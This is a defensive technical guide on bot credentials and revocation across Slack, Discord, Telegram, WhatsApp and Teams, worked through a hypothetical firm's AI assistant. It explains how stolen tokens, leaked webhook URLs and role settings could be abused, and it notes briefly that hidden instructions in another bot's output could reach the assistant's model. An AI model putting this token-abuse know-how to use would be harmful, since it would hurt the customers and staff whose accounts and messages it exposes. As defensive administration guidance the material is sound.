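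By default, any member except guests and people with Slack's Frontline type of account can remove an app, according to Slack's *Remove apps and customised integrations from your workspace*. At Larkfield, a new employee could therefore take the assistant offline for everyone. App approval prevents this by limiting removal to workspace owners and app managers. But if the office manager is the only owner and is on holiday, nobody else can remove a misbehaving bot, so she should appoint a second app manager.

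If the problem concerns one person's token, an administrator may not need to remove the whole app. They can open the app's configuration page, find that person in the list of authorised members and revoke their authorisation.

When a large company installs an app at organisation level, its administrators can remove it from some workspaces or uninstall it everywhere. Slack's *Manage apps in an Enterprise organisation* adds that administrators can't use their dashboard to remove apps installed in a single workspace, so a workspace owner or app manager has to do it. Slack's *Managing apps, workflows, and connector permissions* describes an API method, `admin.apps.uninstall`, that can uninstall an app from one workspace, several or the whole organisation. The method needs a user token with an administrative scope. That token belongs in the inventory too, because it could be used to remove every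 bot in the company.

Restricting an app blocks new installations, but existing ones continue to work. Organisation administrators can also choose who may start an interaction with an app and, where Slack has rolled out the feature, which channels it may appear in. These settings limit use of the app without revoking its tokens.

### When the installer leaves

Slack's pages seem inconsistent about what happens to a bot when the person who installed it leaves the company. According to its developer pages, bot tokens aren't tied to a person, so the app stays installed after the installer's account is deactivated. According to Ussery, an app built entirely on user tokens breaks when that user's account ends.

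According to Slack's help centre, some apps deactivate automatically when the installer's account does. Bot users, slash commands and incoming webhooks remain active, but an app that requires permissions specific to that member may stop working completely. An internal app, one the organisation built for itself, may also deactivate if all its collaborators have left.

When an administrator leaves a Slack workspace or is removed from it, the apps they installed there also deactivate, and Slack doesn't warn current members, according to the University of Michigan's support article *Slack*. The apps should keep working if the administrator stays as an ordinary member. Another administrator can restore deactivated apps by reinstalling them.

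Token types explain much of this. An app that uses only a bot token should keep working, while one that needs the installer's user token loses that token. An app that uses both may keep answering questions but fail when it searches private channels. Apps with no remaining collaborators are a separate risk, even if they use only bot tokens. Michigan's account is harder to explain this way, because Michigan says that a departing administrator's apps stop working but doesn't say which tokens they used. The apps may have depended on user tokens, or removing someone from a university workspace may have different effects from closing an account. The article doesn't include enough detail to tell.

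To prepare for an installer's departure, Michigan suggests having one administrator install all the apps or keeping a separate record of who installed each. Before an installer leaves, someone should check which apps use that person's token and reinstall those under another account. When Slack reactivates a bot integration, it generates a new bot token, and the program won't work until someone gives it the new one.

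At Larkfield, the staff developer is the only collaborator on the Slack app. If he leaves before adding another, the office manager may have to add herself as a collaborator before she can reinstall the app. Slack allows this on its Business+ and Enterprise plans, according to Slack's *Add internal app collaborators*. On Business+, she can add herself only if Slack has approved a request to export data from all the workspace's channels and conversations. It would be much easier for the developer to add a second collaborator before he leaves. That person would control the app's settings but not the program or its server.

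Bot tokens also create a security problem. They don't depend on the developer's Slack account, so closing it won't disable any copy he has kept. His own user tokens will stop working, but Larkfield still needs to replace the bot token, any app-level token, the client secret and the signing secret. It should also replace any webhooks.

### AI clients and Slack's MCP server

An AI program can also use Slack without appearing there as a bot. Slack runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to connect to outside tools and data. A program that connects to the server, called an MCP client, can search messages and files, read channels, send messages, create channels and edit shared documents.

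Each client needs a registered Slack app with a fixed ID, and Slack accepts only Marketplace apps and an organisation's internal apps. The server doesn't support the automatic registration on connection that some MCP clients use elsewhere. Workspace administrators approve and manage these apps as they do any others. Each user then signs in through OAuth and consents, and the client receives a user token for that person.

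Because these are user tokens, a client sends messages under the person's name. It can also search that person's private channels and direct messages if the token has the relevant scopes. Slack has separate scopes for many of these powers. Searching public channels requires `search:read.public`, searching private channels requires `search:read.private`, and sending a message requires `chat:write`. A team that wants its client only to look things up can leave out `chat:write`.

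Claude.ai, Claude Code, Perplexity and Cursor have ready-made connections. A developer can also build one, or reuse the app behind an existing bot. A reused app may hold a bot token that gives access to three channels and user tokens that together give access to most of the company's Slack, so an administrator who knows only about the bot could easily underestimate how much the app can access.

Slack's sample code for an app of this kind sends the user's Slack token to OpenAI along with the question, and OpenAI's service uses the token to contact Slack's MCP server. The sample also sets the approval option to "never", so the service doesn't wait for confirmation before it uses a Slack tool. Slack is stricter about workflow code, recommending that developers send its short-lived tokens only to Slack.

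An IP allowlist also applies to the MCP server. If the model provider makes the calls, the app owner has to list the provider's addresses, and the list then no longer limits the token to the owner's server. Administrators can follow MCP activity in Slack's audit logs. They can revoke one member's authorisation to cut off that person's AI client, or remove the app to cut off everyone's. If the app also runs a bot, removing the app removes the bot too.

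## Discord: one bot token for every server

When Larkfield's developer registered the firm's Discord app, Discord gave it one bot token. That token identifies the assistant in the customers' server and would identify it in any other server that admitted it. A Slack customer can revoke its own workspace's token without affecting anyone else, but a Discord server has no token of its own. Its administrators decide what the bot may do there, while the app owner controls the token.

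Every app now gets a bot user automatically, according to Discord's *OAuth2*, although Discord's introductory guide describes adding one as a separate step. An app registered only to let people sign in with Discord therefore has a bot token too, and it belongs in the inventory.

The app owner can turn off the "Public Bot" setting so that only they can add the bot to servers. If the setting is on, anyone with the bot's link can add it to a server where they have the necessary permissions. Either way, an owner who wants a separate token for each server has to register a separate app for each.

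### Scopes, permissions and intents

Discord splits control of a bot across three settings. Its developer pages call a server a "guild", so many of the names below include that word.

| Control | Who sets it | Where it applies | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | The developer requests it and the person installing or authorising the app approves it | One authorisation | Whether the bot joins a server, or what a user token may do |
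| Server permission | The server's administrators | One server or channel | What the bot user may do there |
| Gateway intent | The app owner, with Discord's review for larger apps | Every server | Which events and data the bot receives |

On Discord, the `bot` scope only adds the bot to a server. The bot can then call most of Discord's methods, subject to its permissions in that server, whereas a Slack bot token can call only the methods its scopes allow. In the formula for effective authority, *S* contains almost everything on Discord and most of the limits come from *P*, so a reviewer learns much more from the permissions in an installation link than from its scopes.

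Intents determine what data Discord sends over the Gateway, the connection through which a bot's program receives events. The program specifies its intents when it connects. Three are privileged, and the owner must turn these on in the Developer Portal, Discord's site for managing apps. Guild Presences covers who is online and what they are doing; Guild Members covers arrivals, departures and the full member list; and Message Content covers the text, attachments and polls in messages.

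Without the Message Content intent, a bot still learns that someone has posted, but the fields for what they wrote are empty, with a few exceptions. Discord's *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent* explains that this intent controls message data everywhere, including in messages the bot fetches itself. A bot with permission to read a channel's history may therefore see who posted and when, but not most of what they wrote.

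Larkfield could avoid the intent by having customers ask questions through a slash command, which they select after typing "/". Slash commands don't need a privileged intent. If the assistant also had to summarise whole conversations, it would probably need Message Content.

A program can request fewer intents than the owner has turned on, but anyone with the bot token can open a new connection and request all of them. To prevent this, the owner has to turn off unneeded intents in the Developer Portal and then restart the bot, because the change affects only new connections.

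Since 10 June 2026, an app has needed Discord's approval to keep privileged intents once more than 10,000 people can see it across all its servers. Some of Discord's pages still mention the previous threshold of 100 servers. According to Discord's *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review*, owners have 90 days to apply after a notice and must reapply every year. Larkfield's assistant is far below the threshold, so Discord won't check whether it needs to read every message.

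Intents apply to the whole app, so a server administrator can't turn off Message Content for one server. To stop a bot from reading a channel, the administrator has to deny it permission to view that channel.

### The permission integer

Discord stores a set of permissions as a single whole number. Each permission has its own power of two, so every combination has a different total. Discord's *Permissions* gives View Channel the value 1024, Send Messages 2048 and Read Message History 65536. A simple support bot that needs all three has this total:

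*1024 + 2048 + 65536 = 68608*

These values match Discord's table as of July 2026, and Discord's change log lists no changes to them from August to October. An installation link with `permissions=68608` requests those three permissions.

In a link, `permissions=8` means Administrator, which grants every permission and overrides restrictions on individual channels, although the smaller number may suggest less access. Larger numbers can also include Administrator. For example, 68616 combines it with the three permissions above. A reviewer can check any number by converting it to hexadecimal (base 16). If the last digit is 8, 9 or a letter from A to F, the number includes Administrator.

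Ordinary addition works only if each permission appears once. Adding View Channel twice gives 2048, which is the value of Send Messages. Programs avoid this error by combining the values with a bitwise OR, which counts each permission once however often it appears.

The total of 68608 doesn't include permission to reply in threads. That requires Send Messages in Threads, which has the value 274877906944 and brings the total to 274877975552. Discord's *Server and Channel Management* describes View Channel as covering message history, but the full table lists Read Message History separately, so a reviewer should check for both.

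The bot can also have more permissions than the number in the link includes, because Discord combines the permissions from the bot's own roles with those the server gives everyone through its default role, @everyone. If @everyone allows adding reactions, which has the value 64, the assistant can add them too, and its total is 68672. Removing a permission from the bot's role has no effect if @everyone also grants it.

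If a Discord server requires two-factor authentication, a bot can use Administrator, Manage Roles and some other powerful permissions there only if its owner has two-factor authentication turned on. This makes the owner's account harder to break into, but someone who has copied the bot token doesn't need to sign in to that account.

### Permissions in individual channels

Administrators can change permissions in one channel through *overwrites*, which allow or deny permissions to a role or a member. Discord applies the overwrites for @everyone first, then those for the member's other roles, then the member's own. At each stage it applies denials before allowances, so if one of a bot's roles denies a permission and another allows it, the bot has that permission.

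If the volunteer who runs Larkfield's server makes #announcements read-only by denying Send Messages to @everyone, the assistant's permission total in that channel falls from 68608 to 66560. If he then allows Send Messages for the assistant's role, the total returns to 68608. If he denies it to the assistant's own account, the total falls to 66560 again, and only the Administrator permission would override that denial.

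The calculated total can include permissions a bot can't use. If an administrator denies a bot View Channel, Discord ignores its other permissions in that channel, even if the total still includes Send Messages. Similarly, a bot that can't send messages can't attach files.

Administrators can also change permissions for several channels at once, because Discord lets them group channels into categories. A channel with the same permissions as its category stays synced to it. If the volunteer allows the assistant to view a category, the assistant can view every synced channel in it.

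In October 2026, Discord added methods that return a member's calculated permissions in a server or channel. By default, the channel method leaves out permissions that have no effect because another permission is denied. An owner can use the channel method to check a calculation, but the program making the request needs permission to view the channel.

### Role hierarchy and Manage Roles

Every role in a Discord server has a position, starting with @everyone at 0. Suppose Larkfield's server has a Customer role at position 1, Helper at 2, Assistant at 3 and Moderator at 4, and the assistant has only the Assistant role besides @everyone. If it also had the Manage Roles permission, it could edit or assign the Customer and Helper roles, but not the Moderator role.

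The role hierarchy also limits who the assistant can act against. With the Kick Members permission, it could remove someone whose highest role was Helper, but not a moderator.

Escalation is still possible through a lower role that has permissions the bot lacks. If helpers can ban people, a customer who got the assistant to give them the Helper role could then ban other customers. Moving the Assistant role below Helper would prevent this, but a bot with Manage Roles could apparently still add its own permissions to @everyone, which is below every other role.

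Manage Roles also lets a bot edit channel overwrites. Usually, the bot can allow or deny only permissions that it has in the server or the parent channel. The exception is a bot that has Manage Roles through an overwrite in the channel itself, where Discord's interface calls the permission "Manage Permissions". Such a bot could apparently grant permissions there that it doesn't have, so a reviewer should check channel overwrites as well as server-wide permissions.

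Discord lists no exception to the role hierarchy for bots with Administrator. An Administrator bot with a low-ranked role probably couldn't ban the moderators, but it could read and delete every channel.

### Channels the bot can't view

Discord has traditionally sent bots the names and settings of every channel in a server, including those they couldn't view. Someone who stole a bot token could therefore learn, for example, that a private channel called #redundancies existed, even if they couldn't read it. Discord's *Change Log* describes a change to this behaviour, due on 16 November 2026.

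Under the new rule, a bot that requests a server's channel list receives only the channels it can view. Gateway events still include hidden channels, but Discord replaces their names with `___hidden___` and removes most other details. It keeps their IDs, types, positions and categories, so the bot can count hidden channels and see where they are in the list. When someone gives the bot access to a hidden channel, Discord sends its full details.

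It's unclear whether the change took effect on time. On 24 November, Discord still said it would start on the 16th, and the change log had no entry confirming or postponing it. An owner can check by having a bot request the channel list in a server where it can't view one of the channels. If that channel is missing, the change has taken effect for that method.

The change makes it harder to use a bot to audit a server, because its report may leave out channels with no obvious sign that they are missing. Giving the bot the Administrator permission would solve this but greatly increase the damage a thief could do with its token. A human administrator can check the hidden channels instead.

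### User tokens and the client secret

A Discord user token lets an app act for a person who has authorised it. In Discord's example, the token lasts seven days and comes with a refresh token. Its scopes can let the app read the person's email address, linked accounts and server list. None of the generally available scopes lets an app post in a server under the person's name, so a stolen Discord user token usually allows less than a stolen Slack one.

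The `guilds.join` scope lets an app add the person to a server. The app also needs its bot token, and the bot must already be in that server with permission to create invitations. If the bot is public, a thief who copied both the bot token and the person's access token could add the bot to a server of their own and then add the person.

On Discord, revoking an access token or a refresh token revokes every token from the same authorisation, but this isn't true on Slack with token rotation. Discord also requires the app's client ID and secret to revoke a token, so a stranger who finds a leaked user token can't revoke it, whereas on Slack they could.

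Deleting a user token from the program's database doesn't revoke it, so Discord's guide for games that let players unlink their Discord accounts recommends revoking the token too. A person can also withdraw their authorisation without going through the program, and Discord can notify the program when this happens.

Discord also lets developers exchange the client ID and client secret for a token that acts for the app's owner, with no consent screen. This is meant as a quick way to test a program. The token in Discord's example lasts seven days and has no refresh token, but anyone with the secret can request another.

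Larkfield's Discord app belongs to the developer's personal account, so a thief with the app's client secret could request a token for that account. With scopes such as `email`, `connections` and `guilds`, the thief could learn the developer's email address, linked accounts and servers. Replacing the bot token wouldn't prevent this.

A team isn't tied to one person's account, so if a team owned the app, the token could have only two scopes: `identify`, which covers basic profile information, and `applications.commands.update`, which lets the holder change the app's commands. A thief could still use the secret to interfere with the assistant's slash commands, but not to read the developer's email address.

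### Webhook URLs

A Discord webhook URL contains an ID and a token. As on Slack, anyone who has the URL can post in one channel. On Discord, though, the sender can also choose a different name and picture for each message, according to Discord's *Webhook Resource*. Someone with a leaked URL could therefore post under a Larkfield employee's name.

Anyone who has the webhook's URL can also rename or permanently delete the webhook without any other credential. Someone who finds a leaked URL can therefore disable it immediately, but a vandal can also use it to stop legitimate notices. Moving the webhook to another channel requires the Manage Webhooks permission.

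A bot with the Manage Webhooks permission can list the server's webhooks, including the tokens of those that accept incoming posts. Someone who stole the bot's token could apparently copy these webhook tokens and keep posting after the server had removed the bot.

An app can also request a webhook through OAuth with the `webhook.incoming` scope. The person approving the request chooses a channel, and Discord returns the webhook's URL and an access token. Each approval creates a new webhook, so an app installed in many places may have a lot of URLs to protect.

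### Ways to withdraw access on Discord

Most of these actions affect only one server, one person or one webhook. The app owner or a team member has to reset the bot token to make a stolen copy useless everywhere.

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the bot token | The app owner, or a team member with the Developer role or above | The old token in every server | User tokens, the client secret and webhooks |
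| Delete the bot's integration from a server | Anyone with Manage Guild there | The bot's membership and its associated webhooks | The bot token and its access to other servers |
| Remove one of the bot's roles | Someone with Manage Roles and a high enough role | The permissions that only that role gave | The bot's membership and what @everyone may do |
| Revoke a user token | Anyone with that token, the client ID and the client secret | All tokens from that authorisation | The bot token and other people's authorisations |
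| Delete a webhook | Anyone with its URL, or with Manage Webhooks | Posting through that webhook | Other webhooks and the bot itself |

If someone steals the assistant's bot token, the volunteer can protect the customers' server by removing the bot. The thief can't use the token to add the bot back, because bots can't accept ordinary invitations and a person with the right permissions has to add them. But the token would still work in other servers, and none of Discord's methods for managing a server resets it.

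Removing the bot from a server may not stop people from using the app there, because members can install the app to their own accounts if it supports that. If administrators deny the Use External Apps permission, members can still use the app, but its replies are visible only to the member who used it.

Discord also resets bot tokens automatically, for example after some public leaks or when a program uses up its limit of 1,000 new Gateway sessions in 24 hours. In the second case, Discord ends all the app's sessions, resets the token and emails the owner, who has to give the program the new token. A program that keeps crashing and restarting could therefore take the bot offline in every server, and someone who stole the token could cause the same outage deliberately.

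### Developer teams and ownership

A Discord app can belong to one person or to a developer team. Team ownership lets several people manage the app, and each member must have two-factor authentication turned on. Discord's *Managing Your Developer Team* describes four roles:

- The owner controls everything, including whether to delete an app or the team. Each team has only one owner.
- Admins can manage members and apps but can't delete the apps or the team.
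- Developers can see the client secret, reset the bot token and change the address to which Discord sends slash commands.
- Read-only members can see information about the apps and add the team's private bots to servers.

The Developer role therefore gives a person effective control of the bot in every server. When a developer leaves, someone should remove them from the team and also replace the bot token and client secret. Roles apply to all of the team's apps, up to 75, so a contractor who joins to fix one bot gains access to the others. A separate team for that bot would avoid this.

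At Larkfield, moving the Discord app to a team would let a second employee reset its token if the developer were away. It would also prevent anyone from using the client secret to get a token for the developer's personal account. But once an app belongs to a team, nobody can transfer it back to a personal account. The firm should therefore decide who will own the team before moving the app, and avoid using a contractor's team.

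Changing a team's owner can take much longer than adding a member. Discord says that only the current owner can request the transfer, and that both the current and new owners must agree within 30 days. Teams that own verified apps must go through Discord's support staff, who remove the apps' verification before the transfer. The new owner must then reapply for it.

Discord says a transfer usually takes 30 to 60 days, and it allows one request per team or app in a 90-day period. It may delay or refuse a transfer if someone has recently reported a compromised account. Verified bots have no limit on the number of servers they can join, so a large bot that loses its verification may be unable to join more until Discord approves it again.

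If the owner is locked out of their account, Discord directs them to its support staff, who may require more proof of identity. The transfer guide has no separate procedure for an owner who has died or stopped responding, and other team members can't request a transfer on the owner's behalf. An existing admin or developer could still reset the bot token and keep the assistant running, but they couldn't delete the app or choose a new owner.

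A personally owned app is more vulnerable because only its owner can access its settings. If Larkfield's developer left without transferring the app and then stopped answering messages, the firm might have to register a new app and ask the volunteer to add it to the customers' server and remove the old bot. The old token would remain valid but would no longer give access to that server.

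## Telegram and WhatsApp: bots tied to an owner account or a phone number

A Telegram bot belongs to one person's Telegram account, and normally only that person can replace the bot's token. A WhatsApp bot works through a phone number, which may belong to a business or to one employee. A firm can run a bot on either service for years before discovering, after a leak, that nobody on its staff can revoke the bot's credentials.

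### The BotFather token

To register a bot, a person sends `/newbot` to BotFather and chooses a name and a username. Telegram then issues a token consisting of a number, a colon and a string of characters. The token has no scopes, so *S* in the formula for effective authority contains every method in the Bot API, the interface programs use to control Telegram bots. The bot's settings and its position in each chat limit what it can do.

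Someone who copied Larkfield's Telegram token could post in the customers' group as the assistant, answer customers' private messages and change the bot's profile picture. Telegram lets a bot send up to 30 messages a second for free, so a thief could send a false payment notice to 1,000 customers in about 33 seconds. The thief couldn't send it to people who had never contacted the bot, because a bot can't start a conversation. If the bot has a balance of Stars, Telegram's currency for digital goods, the thief could also spend them on gifts.

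The thief could read incoming messages too. A bot's program either requests new messages with Telegram's `getUpdates` method or has Telegram send them to a web address. Telegram keeps undelivered messages for up to 24 hours, and with `getUpdates` it counts a message as delivered only when the program requests later ones. A thief could apparently read the waiting messages and leave them in the queue for the real program. If the bot uses a web address, `getUpdates` doesn't work, but the thief can replace the address with their own. The real program then stops receiving messages, and the owner can find the new address by calling `getWebhookInfo`. The secret that Telegram includes in its requests to the address doesn't prevent the replacement, because whoever sets the address also chooses the secret.

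The token doesn't give access to the owner's personal account, so a thief can't use it to read the owner's own chats. The thief also can't transfer or delete the bot, because BotFather takes those instructions from the owner's account. Connecting the bot to the owner's account, as described below, removes some of this protection.

### What a bot sees in a group

Bots in groups start in *privacy mode*, which limits the messages they receive. In Larkfield's group, the assistant receives commands addressed to it, customers' replies to its messages, and service messages, which announce events such as a new member. It also receives a general command such as `/start` if it was the last bot to post. It doesn't receive a conversation between two customers about their hotels. Privacy mode has no effect in private chats or channels, where the bot receives everything.

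The owner can turn off privacy mode through BotFather, but the change takes effect in a group only after someone re-adds the bot. A group administrator can get the same result by making the bot an administrator, because Telegram sends administrator bots every message. Promoting the bot so that it can delete spam therefore also lets it read the whole conversation, and its program may pass all of that to the language model.

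Members can see a bot's privacy setting in the group's member list. The program can check it with the `getMe` method, which returns the field `can_read_all_group_messages`. Despite its name, the field shows only whether privacy mode is off for the bot in general. It should still be false for a bot that reads everything in one group because it is an administrator there, so a reviewer also has to check the bot's role in each group.

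Telegram bots usually can't see each other's messages. If the owner turns on bot-to-bot communication, a bot that is an administrator or has privacy mode off receives everything other bots post in the group. A hidden instruction in another bot's output could then reach the assistant's model.

Since May 2026, people have also been able to use some Telegram bots in chats the bots haven't joined. Once a bot's owner turns on guest mode, anyone can mention the bot in a message to get a reply. The bot receives that message and the message it replies to, if any, but no earlier history and no list of members. According to Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*, the bot can also see replies to the message that mentioned it. A customer could therefore pass another customer's message to the bot by replying to that message and mentioning the bot, even after an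 administrator has removed the bot from the group.

### Replacing, removing and transferring a bot

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a new token with `/token` | The owner, through BotFather | The old token in every chat | The bot's groups and settings |
| Remove the bot from a group | An administrator of the group | The bot's membership there | The token, other groups and any guest mode |
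| Block the bot | Any user | Private messages from the bot to that user | Groups that both belong to |
| Delete the bot with `/deletebot` | The owner, through BotFather | The bot everywhere | Messages its program has already copied |

After a leak, the owner should generate a new token and then call `getMe` with the old one to confirm that it fails. A new token may not undo what the thief did with the old one, so the owner should also check the web address and the bot's profile. Deleting the bot is permanent and frees its username. Someone else could presumably register that name and receive messages from customers who follow an old link.

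Telegram lets a bot's owner transfer it to another user, although some forum answers claim otherwise. The owner sends `/mybots` to BotFather, selects the bot and transfers it to the new owner, who must have interacted with the bot at least once. The transfer is permanent and gives the new owner full control, including access to the bot's messages and the power to delete it.

Larkfield needs this procedure because its former contractor still owns the bot. He can read its messages, take it offline by generating a new token, or give it to someone else. The firm can use the token on its server but can't replace it. The office manager should send the bot a message and ask the contractor to transfer it to her. She should then generate a new token, since he may have kept a copy of the old one and Telegram doesn't say that a transfer cancels it.

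If the contractor doesn't answer, the firm will have to register a new bot under another username. While the old token still works, the firm can use the old bot to tell customers about the new one. Customers will have to message the new bot first, because it can't start a conversation with them. The notice should also ask them to block the old bot, because the contractor could still use it to contact them.

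### Bots that act for a person's account

In April 2025, version 9.0 of the Bot API expanded what a bot could do for a business account connected to it. Before then, the connection only gave the bot the right to reply to messages. Telegram's *API changelog* lists new methods for deleting messages, changing the account's name and username, posting stories and moving Stars from the account to the bot's balance. Later versions added checklists and the reposting of stories between accounts. In May 2026, Telegram opened these connections to every user under the name Chat Automation.

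The account holder chooses which chats the bot can access and which of 14 rights it has. The right to reply covers only private chats with an incoming message in the last 24 hours. The `can_read_messages` right only lets the bot mark messages as read. The bot apparently receives the messages in the chosen chats even without this right.

These connections let anyone who holds the bot token do more. Suppose Larkfield's head of support connects the assistant to her account to answer hotel owners who write to her directly. A thief with the token could then reply under her name in those chats. If she had also granted the right to transfer Stars, the thief could take her Stars. The record of each message sent this way includes the bot's ID, so an investigator could tell these messages from ones she wrote.

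A user who has connected a bot to her Telegram account can end the connection in her settings without the bot owner's help. Telegram's *Connected business bots* also describes ways to pause the bot in one chat or disconnect it from that chat permanently. The bot's owner can turn the feature off in BotFather, and Telegram then rejects the bot's attempts to act for any connected account. Generating a new token locks out anyone who stole the old one, but presumably leaves the connections in place for the owner's own program.

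### Bots that manage other bots' tokens

Since version 9.6 of Telegram's Bot API, released in April 2026, one bot can manage others. A company might use this to give each customer a personal AI agent. When the customer opens a link and confirms the new bot's name, Telegram creates a bot that the customer owns. The company's bot, called the manager, can then fetch the new bot's token with `getManagedBotToken` or replace it with `replaceManagedBotToken`, according to the release note *Managed Bots*.

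The customer keeps full control through BotFather, but replacing the token there doesn't shut out the manager, because Telegram notifies the manager of the change and the manager can fetch the new token. Telegram's *Managed bots* gives no procedure for separating a bot from its manager. The manager's owner can turn off its management mode, but it's unclear whether this affects existing bots. A customer who no longer trusts the manager can delete the bot and register another directly with BotFather.

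A thief who steals a manager bot's token can get the token of every bot it manages. The manager's owner has to replace the manager's token before the managed bots' tokens, because otherwise the thief could fetch each new token as soon as it existed. A managed bot's profile data contains its manager's ID, so anyone reviewing an unfamiliar bot can check whether it has a manager.

The manager can also restrict use of a managed bot to its owner and up to ten other people. This stops strangers from giving a personal assistant instructions, but someone with the token could still control the bot.

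### Two ways to run an assistant on WhatsApp

A business can connect a bot to WhatsApp through the Business Platform, a paid service from WhatsApp's owner, Meta. A person can also link an assistant to their own WhatsApp account the same way they would link a laptop.

| | Business Platform app | Assistant linked as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | An access token for a system user | A session that the assistant's program stores |
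| Authority | The assets that the business has given the system user, within the token's permissions | The person's account, with no scopes |
| Lifetime | Chosen when the business generates the token | No fixed end, though long inactivity on the phone usually ends it |
| Who can end it | The business's administrators, in its account with Meta | The account holder, on their phone |
| What the platform can do | Limit or remove the business's access | Suspend or disable the person's account |

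A *system user* is an identity that a business creates for automated work, so that a bot doesn't depend on an employee's account. Meta's *Access Tokens Guide* describes system user tokens as long-lived. The business assigns assets to the system user, such as an app or a WhatsApp business account, then generates a token and chooses its expiry date and permissions. Meta's *Access tokens* lists three permissions for developers to select, which cover the business, its WhatsApp accounts and its messaging. A thief with such a token could probably change account settings as well as message customers.

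For most requests, Meta also checks that the system user has access to the account or other resource. If the system user doesn't, Meta rejects the request with error code 200, which a developer could easily mistake for HTTP status 200, the usual code for success. An administrator should therefore be able to block a leaked, unexpired token from a WhatsApp account by removing the system user's access to that account. Revoking the token as well would protect any other assets it can access.

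A vendor that runs WhatsApp bots for other firms gets a separate token for each customer, so a stolen token gives access to only one customer's account. The vendor needs Meta's approval for a higher level of access before it can manage those accounts. A firm that connects only its own account doesn't need this approval, so Meta wouldn't review Larkfield's permissions before its assistant began answering customers.

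A linked assistant has much broader authority. The account holder opens the Linked devices screen on their phone and scans a code that the assistant's program displays. The program can then read and send messages in the person's family and work chats, because WhatsApp has no setting that limits a linked device to certain conversations. The program typically keeps the session in files on its host, where a thief might copy them.

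The account holder can log the assistant out from the same screen on their phone, even if they can't reach the host. WhatsApp has generally logged out linked devices after about 14 days without activity on the phone, but owners can't rely on this to disconnect an assistant, since most people use their phones every day. In September 2026, WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a safety warning for unofficial Web clients* (2026) reported that a test version for Android showed a warning on this screen when someone had connected through unofficial software, which could help people notice an assistant they had forgotten.

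### WhatsApp's rules for AI assistants

Since 15 January 2026, Meta has let companies offer general-purpose AI assistants on the Business Platform only where the law requires it to. The rule doesn't affect businesses that use AI to support their own customers, according to 9to5Mac. Larkfield could therefore offer an assistant that answers questions about its booking software. Meta might not allow the assistant if it also wrote essays and planned holidays, because the terms let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which technologies the rule covers.

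The exceptions depend on where the user is. In October 2026, they covered Brazil, Türkiye and the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*. A company in Berlin could offer a general assistant to users in Germany but not in Britain.

In Europe, this access depends partly on a temporary order. In June 2026, the European Commission told Meta to restore access for rival chatbots while it investigates whether the ban breaks competition law. Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta said it would appeal. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta must restore the earlier conditions, including free replies to users.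 An assistant could still lose its access after a court ruling or at the end of the investigation, even if its tokens remained valid.

For personal accounts, WhatsApp's *Terms of Service EEA* require people to use the service in authorised ways and let WhatsApp suspend or disable accounts that break its rules. The terms also restrict unauthorised automated use, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026). A person who links an unofficial assistant to their account therefore risks losing both the account and the bot.

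It's hard to tell how often this happens. In autumn 2026, several users of the AI assistant Instinct said that WhatsApp had banned them. One posted a screenshot of a ban with no option to request a review, which he said came right after he signed up. But The Indian Express' *Instinct fixes WhatsApp disruption* (2026) describes the bans' connection to Meta's AI rules only as a concern. Instinct also uses its own phone number, so at least some of these people may have only exchanged messages with it. Their reports don't show what WhatsApp does to people who link an assistant as a device.

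WhatsApp may soon offer an official alternative. *WhatsApp will soon let users chat with third-party AI agents* (Mendes, 2026) describes a planned feature that would let people connect up to five outside agents and give them tasks. If the feature gives each agent its own permissions, a person could use an assistant without giving it access to their whole account.

### Lost phones, lost numbers and departing staff

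A Telegram bot doesn't need a phone number, but its owner's account has one. If the owner loses their phone but is still signed in on a laptop, they can use BotFather there to replace the token or transfer the bot. If they lose every signed-in device, they'll usually need a replacement SIM card with the same number to receive a sign-in code.

A bot can keep running after its owner has permanently lost the account, because the program needs only the token. The firm may not notice a problem until the token leaks. Nobody can then generate a new token, and group administrators can only remove the bot from one group at a time. Telegram has a support account for bot developers, but its guide to bots has no procedure for recovering a bot from a lost owner account. The firm should move to a new bot before the token leaks.

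Someone else may also gain control of the number. In a *SIM swap*, a criminal persuades a mobile company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card and receives the victim's sign-in codes. If the victim's Telegram account has no additional password, the criminal could sign in and generate new tokens for every bot the victim owns. On WhatsApp, the criminal could register the number on another phone and link their own devices to it, though a WhatsApp PIN makes this harder. Mobile companies also reassign numbers that customers give up, so a firm should keep paying for any number its bots depend on.

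An employee who leaves can cause similar problems without doing anything wrong. If Larkfield had linked an assistant to a salesperson's own WhatsApp account, the salesperson would leave with the number and the customers' conversations. The firm could stop the program and delete the session from its server, but only the salesperson could log out a copy of the session stored elsewhere. With the Business Platform, the firm could keep the same number and system user when staff changed. It would still need a second administrator on its Meta account in case the first one left or lost access.

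## Microsoft Teams and Google Chat: bots governed by the company directory

On Microsoft Teams and Google Chat, a company's administrators can withdraw much of a bot's authority even if its developer has left or won't answer. Both services belong to office suites that give each company a *directory*, a central record of its people, groups and apps, and a bot depends on entries there. Microsoft's directory service is Entra ID, and Microsoft calls one organisation's directory a *tenant*. Google keeps people's accounts in Google Workspace but bots' accounts in Google Cloud, its service for developers, so control is more divided than at Microsoft.

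Larkfield's assistant works on neither service. Suppose the firm adapts it for a hotel group with 40 teams in Microsoft Teams and a chain with 60 employees on Google Chat.

### Four records behind one Teams bot

A Teams bot usually depends on four records, and people call several of them "the app".

| Record | Where it is | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Bot resource | The developer's account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | The bot's ID and the address of its program |
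| Entra app registration | The developer's tenant | The app's credentials and the permissions it requests |
| Service principal | Each tenant in which the app has access to data | The permissions that tenant has granted |
| Teams app package | Teams, in each customer's organisation | The app's name, its bot's ID and the permissions it needs in a team or chat |

The service principal represents the app inside one tenant. If the hotel group grants Larkfield's app access to its data, the grant belongs to the service principal in the hotel group's tenant, while the app's credentials stay with its registration in Larkfield's tenant.

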